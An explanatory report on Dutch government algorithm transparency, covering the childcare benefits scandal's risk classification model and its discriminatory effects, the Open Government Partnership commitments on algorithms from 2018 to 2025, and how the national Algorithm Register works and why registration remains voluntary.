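# Dutch Open Government Partnership commitments on algorithms and the national Algorithm Register

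## Why did the Netherlands come under pressure to open up its government algorithms?

The Dutch government has two ways of showing the public how its agencies use algorithms, which are sets of computer rules that sort cases and support or make decisions. It has made commitments about algorithms in its Open Government Partnership action plans since 2018, and since December 2022 it has run the Algorithm Register (Algoritmeregister), a national website where public bodies describe algorithms they use. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry) is responsible for both. Much of the political pressure came from the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

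The Open Government Partnership (OGP) is an international body whose member governments work with civil society to write periodic action plans for more open government. The Netherlands joined in 2011. Each plan consists of commitments, numbered promises with milestones, dates and a responsible organisation. The OGP's own reviewer, the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), first rates each commitment's "potential for results" as unclear, modest or substantial, based on how much it could change if the government carried it out. Later it judges completion and effect. The IRM's *Action Plan Review* of the 2023–2027 Dutch plan rated one of the 17 commitments "substantial" and ten "unclear". The reviewers also linked the plan's emphasis on access to information to the aftereffects of the childcare scandal.

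### How an advance became a debt

Childcare benefit refunds part of the cost of registered childcare to parents who work or study. About 583,000 households received it at the time of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The refund depends on income and ranges from 33.3% of costs for high earners to 96% for low-income households, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the scandal's algorithm.

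The tax office's benefits department pays this money in advance, generally before anyone has checked the claim. It bases the payments on the hours of care, the hourly price and the expected income that parents report. It sets the final amount after the income tax assessment for the year, so a family that used fewer hours or earned more than it predicted owes money back, even if it reported honestly.

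The rule for recovering these debts made them ruinous. The law originally obliged the department to reclaim the whole amount due, with no power to reduce it, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' preliminary study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). Amnesty International describes how a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the tax office to demand back everything it had paid, easily tens of thousands of euros. Officials could also label a parent a fraudster. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. Parents with that label could not get a repayment plan fitted to their means. Poorer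 families had received larger benefits, so they crossed the thresholds more easily and owed more.

### How the risk model chose applications

In 2013 the department began using a risk classification model, an algorithm that estimated how likely a new or amended application was to be incorrect. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reconstructed how the model worked from scorecards, training results and interviews with staff. The department trained the model on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The points for an application added up to a risk score between 0 and 1, and applications that more closely resembled the incorrect examples scored higher. No indicator could produce a high score alone.

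Applications with low scores went through automatically. Accounts differ on which high-scoring applications staff checked. According to one account, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications from a month's run. The department said that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest.

One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and the department's director told the investigators that not holding it raised the risk. Records confirm the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier training runs. The department removed the indicator because it had stopped predicting errors. The Authority found that the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch, although news reports often list dual nationality as another feature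 of the model.

The tax office acknowledged that income had also affected the score since at least March 2016, with low incomes raising it and high incomes lowering it, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, which relays reporting by Trouw and RTL Nieuws. According to the same article, the model was used until July 2020, but the College voor de Rechten van de Mens puts its end in 2019.

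A high score took the application out of the automatic process, which could delay payment, but did not by itself cancel anyone's benefit. It usually led to a request for documents. An official then reviewed the file without being able to see which indicators had produced the score.

Parents knew even less. The tax office did not tell them that an algorithm had selected them, and Amnesty International found that when they asked which evidence was missing, they often got no answer. European data protection law was little help because, on Amnesty's reading, it grants a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision is fully automated. Even a limited human review removes that right. Perversely, this meant that families whose applications the model approved automatically could claim an explanation, while those it flagged for review could not.

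The regulator also had trouble getting reliable information. In July 2017 the tax office told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it held no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director conceded that this statement was incorrect or incomplete.

### The evidence of discrimination

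Three bodies examined whether all this amounted to discrimination, each using a different kind of evidence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied data protection law to what it had found in the department's files. It judged three practices unlawful: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, scoring citizenship in the risk model, and using nationality in the search for organised fraud. It concluded that the scoring and the fraud searches were also discriminatory, because the distinction they drew was out of proportion to its purpose. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) confirms that the state secretary endorsed these conclusions. The IT news site Computable reported that the Authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. The Authority's findings are strong evidence of what the department did, but they do not measure how much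 more often foreigners were investigated.

Amnesty International used the Authority's findings and parliamentary papers to argue that the model amounted to racial profiling under international human rights law. The government objected that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor, that the model processed no data on race or ethnicity, and that the Authority had not shown officials stopping benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that the unequal treatment lay in the selection itself, before any official opened the file. Amnesty is more convincing on the government's first and last objections, since a yes-or-no field for Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality, whatever happens afterwards. It is harder to establish whether this is also racial discrimination in law. The Authority had found a distinction by nationality but not by race, while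 the College voor de Rechten van de Mens held that disadvantage for people of foreign descent counts as racial distinction under Dutch equal treatment law.

The Institute also supplied the missing measurement. After several dozen parents had complained to it, it obtained data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. It put into one group all recipients with a foreign nationality, a second nationality or a recent immigration date (after 1 January 1989), and into the other those who had only Dutch nationality and no recent immigration date. For each kind of check or sanction it then calculated an odds ratio. If *a* people of foreign descent were selected and *b* were not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for people of Dutch descent, then

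$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

A value of 1 would mean no difference. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published the results.

| Check or sanction | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule selecting large benefit awards | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Manual anti-fraud team (CAF) | 16.10 | ended in 2018 |
| Checks through the "calculator" | 1.69 | 1.19 |
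| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist (FSV) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

To illustrate such numbers, the Institute imagined two groups of equal size. With an odds ratio of 3.52, about 78 of every 100 people selected would be of foreign descent. Applying the same formula to the risk model's 2014 figure gives 89 of every 100.

All the differences were statistically significant, but they do not isolate the effect of the citizenship indicator. The Institute compared the groups without adjusting for income or benefit size, and low income is known to have raised the model's score. It deliberately left such alternative explanations for later, because in equal treatment law a gap of this size creates a presumption of discrimination, which the tax office must then disprove in each individual case. The blacklist figures are also rougher than the rest, because the Institute had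 to estimate them from childcare benefit recipients alone.

### What the algorithm did not cause

The most lopsided figure in the table comes from CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators), whose staff worked by hand rather than with the model. The team was set up in 2013 to find organised fraud, mostly through childcare agencies. In one case that Amnesty International describes, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality grew into an investigation of all 6,047 applicants who held it. The rule that picked out large awards was a simple search rule rather than a model, and it too fell far more heavily on people of foreign descent.

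The timing and number of the wrongful accusations also limit how far the model can explain them. According to the Independent Reporting Mechanism, the tax office wrongly accused over 50,000 parents between 2004 and 2019, so the accusations began nine years before the model was in use. If the model sent staff only 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 8,000 over its lifetime, but the department's alternative account, which gives a threshold of 0.8, leaves the true number uncertain.

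Counts of victims differ by date and by whether they include everyone who has come forward, only recognised victims, or only those who have been paid. Amnesty noted that by June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received compensation, while a separate scheme had paid about 70,000 children.

The remaining causes were legal and political. The tax office had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself out of the money it recovered, which Amnesty called a perverse incentive. Parliament had passed the law that the office enforced so rigidly. A parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 found that cabinet and parliament had failed, government services had acted illegally, and the legal system had fallen short. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the inquiry singled out the Council of State, the highest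 administrative court, for continuing to approve "all or nothing" repayment after its disastrous consequences had become known. The court had apologised to parents in 2021. The inquiry also blamed politicians and journalists for goading each other into harsher policy, notably over a 2013 case in which Bulgarian gangs allegedly brought people to the Netherlands to claim benefits.

The model unfairly influenced which parents came under scrutiny. The law, the officials who applied it and the judges who upheld it determined how much a small mistake cost those parents. Amnesty called the algorithm "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

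### Two more warnings and two motions

Another government algorithm, SyRI (System Risk Indication), also drew criticism. It analysed a wide range of personal data to predict who was likely to commit tax or benefit fraud, and the authorities used it only in designated "problem neighbourhoods". In 2019 the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights warned that it endangered human rights, and submitted a brief to the court hearing a challenge to it. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague prohibited the system. According to Amnesty International, the court considered it unlawful and in violation of human rights. The ruling gave legal support to criticism of automated fraud detection five months before the Authority published its findings on childcare benefit.

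In January 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government's spending, extended scrutiny from individual systems to the government as a whole. According to Amnesty's summary, its report *Aandacht voor algoritmes* ("Attention to algorithms") found that the government used algorithms widely but often lacked practical measures against bias. General rules existed, but they were neither specific to algorithms nor applied coherently. The report also found that monitoring was inadequate and that citizens could not see how the government used algorithms.

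On 19 January 2021, days after the government resigned, the MPs Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) put forward a motion in parliament, *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, with two main requests. The first was to exclude nationality, ethnicity and place of birth from every risk model, profile and blacklist in government, including self-learning algorithms. The second was to create a register describing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and on the basis of which datasets, so that everyone could watch for discrimination. The MPs reasoned that deleting the nationality indicator had not removed the danger, because a postcode or even an IP address can also be used to build a discriminatory profile. Their proposed ban did not cover postcodes or IP addresses, so detecting their discriminatory use would depend more on the register.

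That text did not oblige any agency to fill in the register. On 28 October 2021, the same month that Amnesty called for a detailed public registry, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s* to require public bodies to use the register, which it had by then announced. They argued that people could check decisions about themselves only if they had meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. The Interior Ministry cited both motions in the letter that presented the register to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022).

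## What did the action plans promise on algorithms, and what was delivered?

Between 2018 and 2025 the Dutch government put five commitments on algorithms into its OGP action plans. None promised a register, and the first began two and a half years before the January 2021 motion for one. The early commitments were meant to give officials guidance, while the later ones are based on what citizens want to know.

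### 2018–2020: a decision tree and up to three open algorithms

Commitment 6 of the third action plan, "Open Algorithms", addressed public bodies' limited experience of publishing their algorithms. The information department of Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the national roads and waterways, was to set up a task force. The task force would identify the legal, technical, policy and organisational considerations in deciding whether to publish an algorithm, turn them into a decision tree, test it in a pilot and publish some algorithms.

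The Open Government Partnership's *Open Algorithms (NL0031)* sets out the timetable. The task force was to meet twice and draft a plan of action by the end of 2018, then report on the legal and technical background by June 2019. Draft guidelines, a draft decision tree and one published algorithm were due in December 2019. The final versions, with one to three published algorithms, were due in June 2020. Three to five workshops were to share the knowledge during the project. The organisers asked for only €25,000 to €50,000 a year because they expected officials to do most of the work without charging their hours to the project.

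The IRM rated the potential impact of this design as moderate, although the OGP's summary panel lists the commitment's ambition as "high". The reviewers saw the commitment as a possible first step towards transparency. However, the plan gave no criteria for choosing the pilot algorithm and did not explain how the work related to the survey of government algorithms that ministers had promised parliament in October 2017. The reviewers recommended mapping the algorithms with the most influence on government decisions and auditing them for bias.

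The task force held its two meetings, but other priorities and a lack of available staff then stalled the work. This explanation fits the budget, which relied on officials' spare hours. The IRM found no evidence of a draft report, a decision tree or a single published algorithm, and rated completion "limited".

### 2020–2022: an impact assessment, and credit for the register

For the fourth plan the Interior Ministry took the lead itself and dropped the aim of publishing algorithms. Commitment 12 was about giving agencies better tools. The Open Government Partnership's *Improve government purchase and use of algorithms (NL0050)* lists four milestones, all for 2021:

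- a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, by 1 April
- an overview of tools for developing and using more complex algorithms, by 1 April
- an exploration, with public bodies and academics, of shared definitions for AI and algorithms, by 1 May
- better conditions for buying algorithms from companies, by 1 September

The promised tools did not include a register. The ministry reasoned that better tools would help agencies make more deliberate choices, be more open about those choices, and become easier for residents to understand.

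The IRM checks whether each commitment has an "open government lens", meaning that it would make government more transparent, more accountable or more open to participation. It found that Commitment 12 did not, though the commitment's 2018 predecessor had counted as relevant to OGP values. The IRM did not give its reason, but two observations in its design review probably explain the finding. The ministry had not committed to opening up any more algorithms, and it had not said whether anyone outside government would see the completed impact assessments. Unpublished assessments may well prevent discrimination, but they do not inform the public.

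The IRM still rated the potential for results "modest", because the assessment could help agencies find bias in the data behind the algorithms they buy. But that rating covered a cluster of three commitments, and the other two concerned open data and open-source software. The IRM recommended that the ministry publish the assessments and require all public bodies to carry them out when buying algorithms. It also suggested identifying where disclosure was needed most, and cited Amsterdam's algorithm register as an example of how to inform the public.

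The human rights impact assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch name) is the only milestone that was clearly delivered. The government published it in July 2021, about four months late. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the ministry, and Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) have since produced a second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*. They describe it as a tool for discussion and decision-making that gets people from different disciplines who develop or use an algorithm to talk through its consequences. It also applies to systems without artificial intelligence, so it could cover a simple selection rule like the one that picked out large childcare benefit awards.

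The two recommendations about the assessment made some progress outside the action plans. According to a letter to the Dutch Senate, Eerste Kamer (2025), central government agreed in 2022 to map the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems. In a March 2023 debate, the Senate was also promised that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish such assessments. The 2022 agreement is narrower than the IRM had recommended. It covers only new systems in central government, not older ones or those of municipalities, and each public body remains responsible for its own assessments.

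The Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* was fairly generous about overall delivery. The IRM rated completion "substantial" on the grounds that most milestones had been achieved, but it named only the impact assessment as achieved. It could not verify the work on purchasing conditions and did not discuss the shared definitions or the overview of tools. The ministry had struggled to give some commitments a precise definition because it wanted to combine several efforts in each, and the IRM acknowledged that this sometimes made completion hard to judge.

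The reviewers then credited Commitment 12 with the national Algorithm Register, which held 109 algorithms in April 2023. They rated the effect on openness "marginal" because the register had brought government algorithms into one place. There is a case for counting the register, since the same ministry built it and it served the commitment's stated purpose of making government algorithms easier to understand. But the ministry had not promised it in the action plan, and cited the two motions when presenting it to parliament. Without the register, the IRM's account of Commitment 12 contains nothing that the public could use to look up an algorithm. The "marginal" rating is also a poor measure of this commitment because the IRM rates openness for whole clusters, so the same rating covered the open data and open-source work.

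### 2023: algorithms drop out of the plan

Civil society wanted the next plan to go further. On 17 November 2022 the Talking About Information coalition (MCOIG), whose members come from civil society, universities, business and government, presented a manifesto on the information relationship between citizens and the state. Algorithmic transparency was one of its themes. But none of the 17 commitments in the government's fifth plan, published in August 2023, dealt specifically with algorithms. Much of the plan concerned the Open Government Act (Woo), the access-to-information law that had come into force in May 2022.

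The plan still dealt with algorithms, but only marginally. For one of the 17 commitments, Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam foundation that works on technology and society, studied how citizens could gain more control over the personal data government holds about them. Waag concluded that public bodies often fail to give people practical information about how algorithms use their data in decisions. In October 2024 the IRM suggested adding algorithmic transparency to the plan.

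### 2025: three small projects that start from the citizen

The compulsory revision halfway through the four-year plan was an opportunity to add commitments. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned the MCOIG coalition to lead the revision, and the coalition invited proposals in July 2025. The ministry and the coalition then chose seven new commitments. Three of them concern algorithms, and the ministry published them in *Open for Everyone 2.0* in December 2025.

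The ministry's Algorithms and Safeguards team provided €78,710 for the three, or about €26,000 each if they shared it equally. Outside organisations lead all three, with the team as the government partner. The three leaders are all asking what people want to know about government algorithms, and they signed an agreement to coordinate their research.

The consultancy M&I/Partners, which works with the municipality of Rotterdam among others, is responsible for Commitment 7. The consultancy is to find out what residents need to know when an algorithm has played a part in a decision about them, partly so that they can object on more specific grounds. It plans explanations at three levels: a few plain sentences in the decision letter; a fuller account online, perhaps with visualisations; and complete documentation for anyone who wants to check the process.

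Commitment 8 revives an older project. In 2021 the consultancy InnoValor, the University of Twente and three public agencies surveyed citizens about what they wanted to know about algorithms. The answers included which personal data an algorithm uses, who else receives the information, whether a binding decision follows and whether a human is involved. Respondents preferred pictograms, like the symbols that warn viewers about a film's content. InnoValor developed these into the Algorithm Guide and tested it on cases from the land registry and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, but development then stalled. The new commitment is meant to finish the guide and place its symbols where people deal with an agency, so that people don't have to search for them.

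Under Commitment 9, Algo-Rights, Waag Futurelab undertook to design a prototype website through which citizens could send public bodies information requests and complaints about algorithms. The site would publish these in anonymised form and let the public bodies respond. Waag took the idea from FragDenStaat, a German platform that publishes information requests with the official replies. According to the plan, the site depends on public bodies answering, and experience with requests under the Open Government Act shows that they find this difficult.

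| Commitment | Due in 2026 | Due in 2027 | IRM rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Explaining algorithmic decisions (M&I/Partners) | Interview results (April); mock-ups (July); tests with at least 100 citizens (October); final report (November) | Follow-up by the ministry and Rotterdam | Unclear |
| 8. Algorithm Guide (InnoValor) | Interim results (15 September); finished tool, toolkit for agencies and research report (31 October) | Plan for wider use (1 July) | Unclear |
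| 9. Algo-Rights (Waag Futurelab) | Workshops and information page (April); prototype with request and complaint form (June); symposium (September) | Inclusion in government policy | Modest |

### Why the IRM doubted two of the three

The ratings come from the Open Government Partnership's *Midterm Review* (2026). They are lower than those for the revised plan as a whole, in which 60% of commitments reached "modest" or better.

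The reviewers found it unclear what another set of guidelines under Commitment 7 would change, because Dutch agencies already have guidebooks, model frameworks and model contract provisions on algorithms. They did see promise in one use of the results. The ministry's team plans to draw on them in a current revision of the General Administrative Law Act, which is to address transparency obligations for algorithms. If that happens, Commitment 7 could matter more than its rating suggests, since a legal duty also binds agencies that would ignore a guideline.

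The reviewers questioned whether anyone would use the pictograms in Commitment 8. The government had never formally adopted them and would decide whether to do so only after InnoValor had finished. The reviewers also warned that the 2021 survey might be out of date, although InnoValor plans to test the new version with citizens.

Commitment 9 did better because it could produce something new, a single website showing everyone, in real time, what people are asking about government algorithms. Government departments have to publish information only after they have processed a request, and they cannot see the requests other departments receive. But the IRM thought the result would depend largely on whether the prototype led to a working site and whether the government adopted it. It advised Waag to consider linking the site to existing systems for information requests.

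The three projects were designed to be exploratory. In March 2026, four months before the ratings came out, a ministry official told the IRM that this let the organisations test new ideas before deciding how to scale them up. That is a reasonable defence of Commitments 7 and 9, which involve work that Dutch agencies have little experience with. It is less convincing for the Algorithm Guide, which had already been through surveys and trials and had stalled for lack of follow-up. The guide needed an agency willing to adopt it, and the 2025 plan does not commit any agency to doing so.

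### What had appeared by December 2026

By early December 2026 all the deadlines for that year had passed. It is unclear whether M&I/Partners and InnoValor met theirs, and the IRM will formally assess completion only after the plan ends in 2027.

More is known about Algo-Rights, which has changed in form. By June 2026, Waag Futurelab was presenting it as a helpdesk for algorithmic problems that was still under development. The first planned users are social workers, library staff and others who help Amsterdam residents with digital matters, because they are often the first to notice when something has gone wrong. Residents are to get direct access later, along with information about earlier reports.

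The change makes sense because people who do not know an algorithm was involved in a decision will not visit a website to complain about it, whereas a trained helper may recognise the problem. But the IRM based its "modest" rating on the prospect of one public platform for all requests about government algorithms. A helpdesk that starts with professionals in one city is further from that platform than the planned website was.

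The consultation also ran late. The plan scheduled workshops on citizens' information needs to finish in April, but Waag Futurelab's *Cancelled* describes a session on data and algorithmic rights planned for 25 June. Residents were to discuss with city staff and the Dutch Data Protection Authority what they would want to know about an algorithm and how they would ask. Waag cancelled the session, though it may have gathered residents' views in other ways. It is also unclear whether the September symposium took place. Waag's own project was due to end on 31 October 2026, nine months before the end of the commitment.

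Public bodies are supposed to put the results to use in 2027, but money may be short by then. Senators stated that the government-wide open government programme stops at the end of 2026, and the state secretary for the interior, van der Burg, did not dispute this in *Beantwoording vragen*, his written answers to the Senate. However, that exchange was about the cost of information management, and the follow-up on algorithms falls mainly to the separate Algorithms and Safeguards team.

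### How far the childcare scandal shaped the commitments

The scandal influenced the register much more clearly than it did these commitments. The first commitment started two and a half years before the government fell, so it could not have been a response to that. The IRM traced it to civil servants' own reflection on how they used data, against a background of expert reports on digitalisation and a 2017 parliamentary debate about biased algorithms.

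The second is less clear-cut. The ministry planned to start work on 1 January 2021, about two weeks before the government resigned, but the scandal was already public. Still, Commitment 12 refers to a 2019 study of how government algorithms are supervised and a 2019 letter to parliament about safeguards. The Open Government Partnership's IRM design review cites the banned SyRI system and the Court of Audit's criticism of government algorithms.

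The IRM mentions the scandal, but not in connection with algorithms. The Open Government Partnership results report for 2020–2022 says the scandal gave political momentum to open government in general. It also connects the scandal with new rules on disclosing officials' policy views and with a programme to improve information management, but does not mention it under Commitment 12. The IRM's later review of the fifth plan linked the scandal to access to information.

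The 2025 commitments come closest, but they don't use the name. In its case for the Algorithm Guide, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations plan attributes growing calls for transparency partly to "a number of incidents". One reason given for Algo-Rights is that victims of algorithmic discrimination need different information from people who are curious about how the government processes data.

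## How do the Amsterdam and national registers work, and is registration compulsory?

Amsterdam had a public algorithm register more than two years before the national government did. Amsterdam and Helsinki each launched a test version in September 2020 at a conference on European internet policy. Saidot, a Finnish company, developed the registers with the two cities. According to VentureBeat, Amsterdam's register held a handful of algorithms at first, though a city official said it would eventually cover all the city's algorithms.

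For each algorithm, Amsterdam listed the training data, described how staff used the predictions and explained how it had checked for bias and other risks. Residents could give feedback. The city also published the name, department and contact details of the person responsible for each algorithm. The national register does not require these details and accepts a general email address or a website.

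The algorithms in Amsterdam's register help the city handle reports of litter, check parking and find illegal holiday rentals, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands wants watchdog to reduce bias in artificial intelligence*. In the same article, Pascal Wiggers, who studies responsible AI at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, said the city's experience showed that it is hard to describe an algorithm in a way everyone can understand and use. People also have to go to the register themselves, so Wiggers would have preferred a clickable logo wherever an algorithm is used. This is an outsider's view, not the city's own evaluation, but the logo idea anticipates the pictograms in Commitment 8 of the 2025 action plan.

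Amsterdam's register still exists alongside the national one. The national standard for describing algorithms is based partly on Amsterdam's register. It also lets agencies link an entry to their own register, where they can add other information.

### The first national version

The national register opened on 21 December 2022. In a letter to parliament that day from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen conceded that the government was often not open enough about its algorithms. The cabinet wanted the law to require checks on algorithms for discrimination and arbitrariness, and she called transparency an important condition for such checks. The aim was for citizens to be able to follow what the government did and question whether it kept to the rules.

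The national register contained little at launch. In the autumn, van Huffelen had asked several agencies to publish descriptions of algorithms that had recently been under investigation, before the end of the year if possible, but only some were public by the launch. Her ministry entered the data by hand in consultation with the agencies. It planned to collect entries automatically from agencies' own registers later, while agencies without a register could add their entries directly to the national site.

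The Algorithm Register's website now lists seven goals, most of them broad, such as increasing trust in government. A more practical goal is to make agencies explain their decision-making in understandable terms when they complete an entry. That could be useful even if few citizens read the entries.

### Who decides what goes in

Each public body decides which of its algorithms to publish, and is responsible for the quality of the descriptions. The register defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically, which would cover almost any software. The government therefore sorts algorithms into three categories:

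- Category A: high-risk AI systems, as defined by the EU AI Act
- Category B: impactful algorithms, broadly those that play a part in decisions affecting people or organisations
- Category C: other algorithms that an agency has some reason to publish

The register focuses on categories A and B, but the boundary between B and C leaves room for judgement. One agency chose category C for an algorithm that automatically checks whether someone can get general child benefit. Another chose category B for an algorithm that helps establish when parents were in a reintegration programme, which can entitle them to childcare benefit. The child benefit check may be in C because it applies fixed legal rules, but it affects a family's income at least as directly as the algorithm in B.

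Ministries have organised the work differently. The health ministry (VWS) began an inventory in 2023 and concluded that six of its associated bodies, including the Health Council, used no algorithms within the register's scope. The justice ministry (JenV) set up a project group that guides its organisations from inventory to publication and helps them write in plain Dutch. If an agency wrongly decides that an algorithm is out of scope, there is no entry for the public to question.

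Responsibility for registration is less clear when one organisation develops an algorithm and another uses it. Under the publication standard, an entry should name the organisation that uses the algorithm, and each such organisation needs a separate entry. But Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that government auditors found uncertainty about whether the developer or the user should register it.

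### What an entry must contain

The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) sets out the fields and what happens when an agency leaves one blank.

| Effect of leaving the field blank | Main fields |
|---|---|
| The entry cannot appear | Name; short description; organisation; status; contact details; category |
| The website shows "field not filled in" | Policy area; start and end dates; purpose and impact; considerations; human intervention; risk management; link to the legal basis; impact assessments; data; technical workings; supplier |
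| Readers see nothing | Explanation of the legal basis; link to the impact assessment; reasons for not carrying one out; links to data sources; source code |

An agency can publish an entry that contains little more than a name, a sentence or two and an email address. The ministry encourages agencies to fill in every field, but says that no field is truly compulsory while there is no legal duty to register.

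One of the more demanding instructions is for "considerations", where an agency should weigh the algorithm's advantages against its disadvantages, mention the alternatives it considered and explain why using the algorithm is justified. The ministry gives the example of a car that scans number plates for unpaid parking. In its model answer, the ministry argues that checking more vehicles with fewer staff justifies a higher chance of a wrongful fine, since drivers can always object. An answer like this lets readers see the trade-off, even if they disagree with it.

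An earlier version of the standard had a separate field for whether an algorithm was self-learning. Under version 1.0, agencies should instead mention this in the technical description, which is meant mainly for specialists, so the information is easier to miss. Agencies need to link to an impact assessment only if they have published it, so the register does not solve the problem of unpublished assessments that the IRM had raised about Commitment 12.

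### What agencies may leave out

Under the standard, agencies are not expected to list algorithms that are still in development or no longer in use. The tax office would therefore not have to register the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, which it had stopped using before the register opened.

Van Huffelen's letter also allowed exceptions for criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence. In a debate in January 2023, the MP Kauthar Bouchallikht objected that the exception for law enforcement curtailed civil rights. Van Huffelen replied that people might abuse published information about such algorithms, and that the Dutch Data Protection Authority could examine them, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Green Left wants mandatory participation in algorithm registry for governments* (2023). Her argument is a good reason to withhold the exact indicators or thresholds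 that trigger an investigation, but a weaker reason to conceal that an algorithm exists or what kinds of personal data it uses.

The exception does not cover every algorithm that looks for errors or fraud. Parliament has asked agencies to publish their automated risk selection tools, which choose files for staff to check, and the cabinet has agreed to map these tools through the register. But agencies may not recognise all of them. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) acknowledges that risk selection can be hard to distinguish from ordinary selection in practice.

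### An entry about parents harmed by the scandal

*Overview of the status of those affected* is an example of a fairly complete entry in the Algorithm Register. It describes an algorithm that tracks compensation for the childcare benefits scandal. UHT, the organisation that runs the compensation scheme, has used the algorithm since December 2021. The entry classifies it as impactful, lists it under social security and gives an email address for questions. UHT last changed the entry on 22 July 2026, and there is also a machine-translated English version.

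Under "purpose and impact", UHT says the algorithm helps it support nearly 70,000 people who have registered as possible victims. The algorithm checks who has been recognised as a victim, whether an application is a duplicate, whether someone is waiting unnecessarily and who should receive certain letters. It takes account of parents who live abroad or are under guardianship, which affects how UHT handles their debts. It also produces management figures.

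The "considerations" field lists five advantages, including speed, consistency and accuracy, and two drawbacks. The algorithm can go wrong if the data are incorrect, and it is less able to deal with unusual situations. UHT responds to both with extra checks, some of them manual. It claims "great precision" but gives no error rate, and it does not mention alternatives, although it should under the standard.

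UHT states under "human intervention" that staff check a file by hand if a victim falls into a special category, but it does not say what the categories are. Staff also use the results to send letters about compensation and other help. The risk management field is blank.

The legal basis is the act that governs the compensation scheme. UHT has carried out a data protection impact assessment and writes that it has acted on the recommendations, but it does not link to the document. It lists no human rights impact assessment, although the entry for a related algorithm, which identifies children entitled to a payment, lists both assessments. UHT argues that using as little personal data as possible reduces the risk of direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination could still occur, and an agency may need more data to detect it. The Interior Ministry is exploring when agencies may use sensitive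 personal data to test for discrimination.

The "data" field covers the €30,000 payments to victims, their partners, the letters they have received, the dates of decisions and whether they are still alive. It omits national identification numbers, addresses, appeals and the number of children, which are listed in the technical description. According to the same description, the algorithm alerts staff when a missing detail has become available or when a parent has no personal case worker. It also helps determine which team should assist a parent, but UHT does not give the criteria. Most of this sounds like a set of fixed rules, but UHT does not state whether the algorithm is self-learning. It also does not name a supplier.

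A parent still waiting for a letter could learn from the entry that a suspected duplicate application or a missing detail might be the cause, and could ask UHT about it. But the entry does not show how often the algorithm makes mistakes, how often staff correct them or what the impact assessment found, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether the algorithm treats parents correctly.

### The law that did not come

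After parliament's October 2021 motion for compulsory use of the register, van Huffelen promised to prepare a legal obligation. She said in her launch letter, and again in the January 2023 debate, that it would start in 2024 at the earliest. The government first had to define which algorithms the obligation would cover and test whether agencies could carry it out. It also wanted to take account of the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

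The plan moved forward for a while, at least on paper. In July 2023 the government promised that the register would contain at least the high-risk algorithms by 2025. Digital Government's *Priority 3.3 Actions*, part of the national digitalisation agenda, listed starting the bill among the results planned for 2024.

In June 2025, officials advised against making registration a legal requirement. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025) warned that a legal obligation would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. The officials proposed "obliging self-regulation" instead.

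State Secretary van Marum followed this advice in a letter of 9 September 2025 from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, calling a legal obligation "not (yet)" appropriate. The ministry would instead develop the Algorithm Framework, its guide to the rules and tools for government algorithms, into a standard that independent IT auditors could use to assess agencies. An agency's leaders would answer for the auditor's findings to a municipal council or similar body. This accountability would support the work of the central regulators. Ministries had also promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

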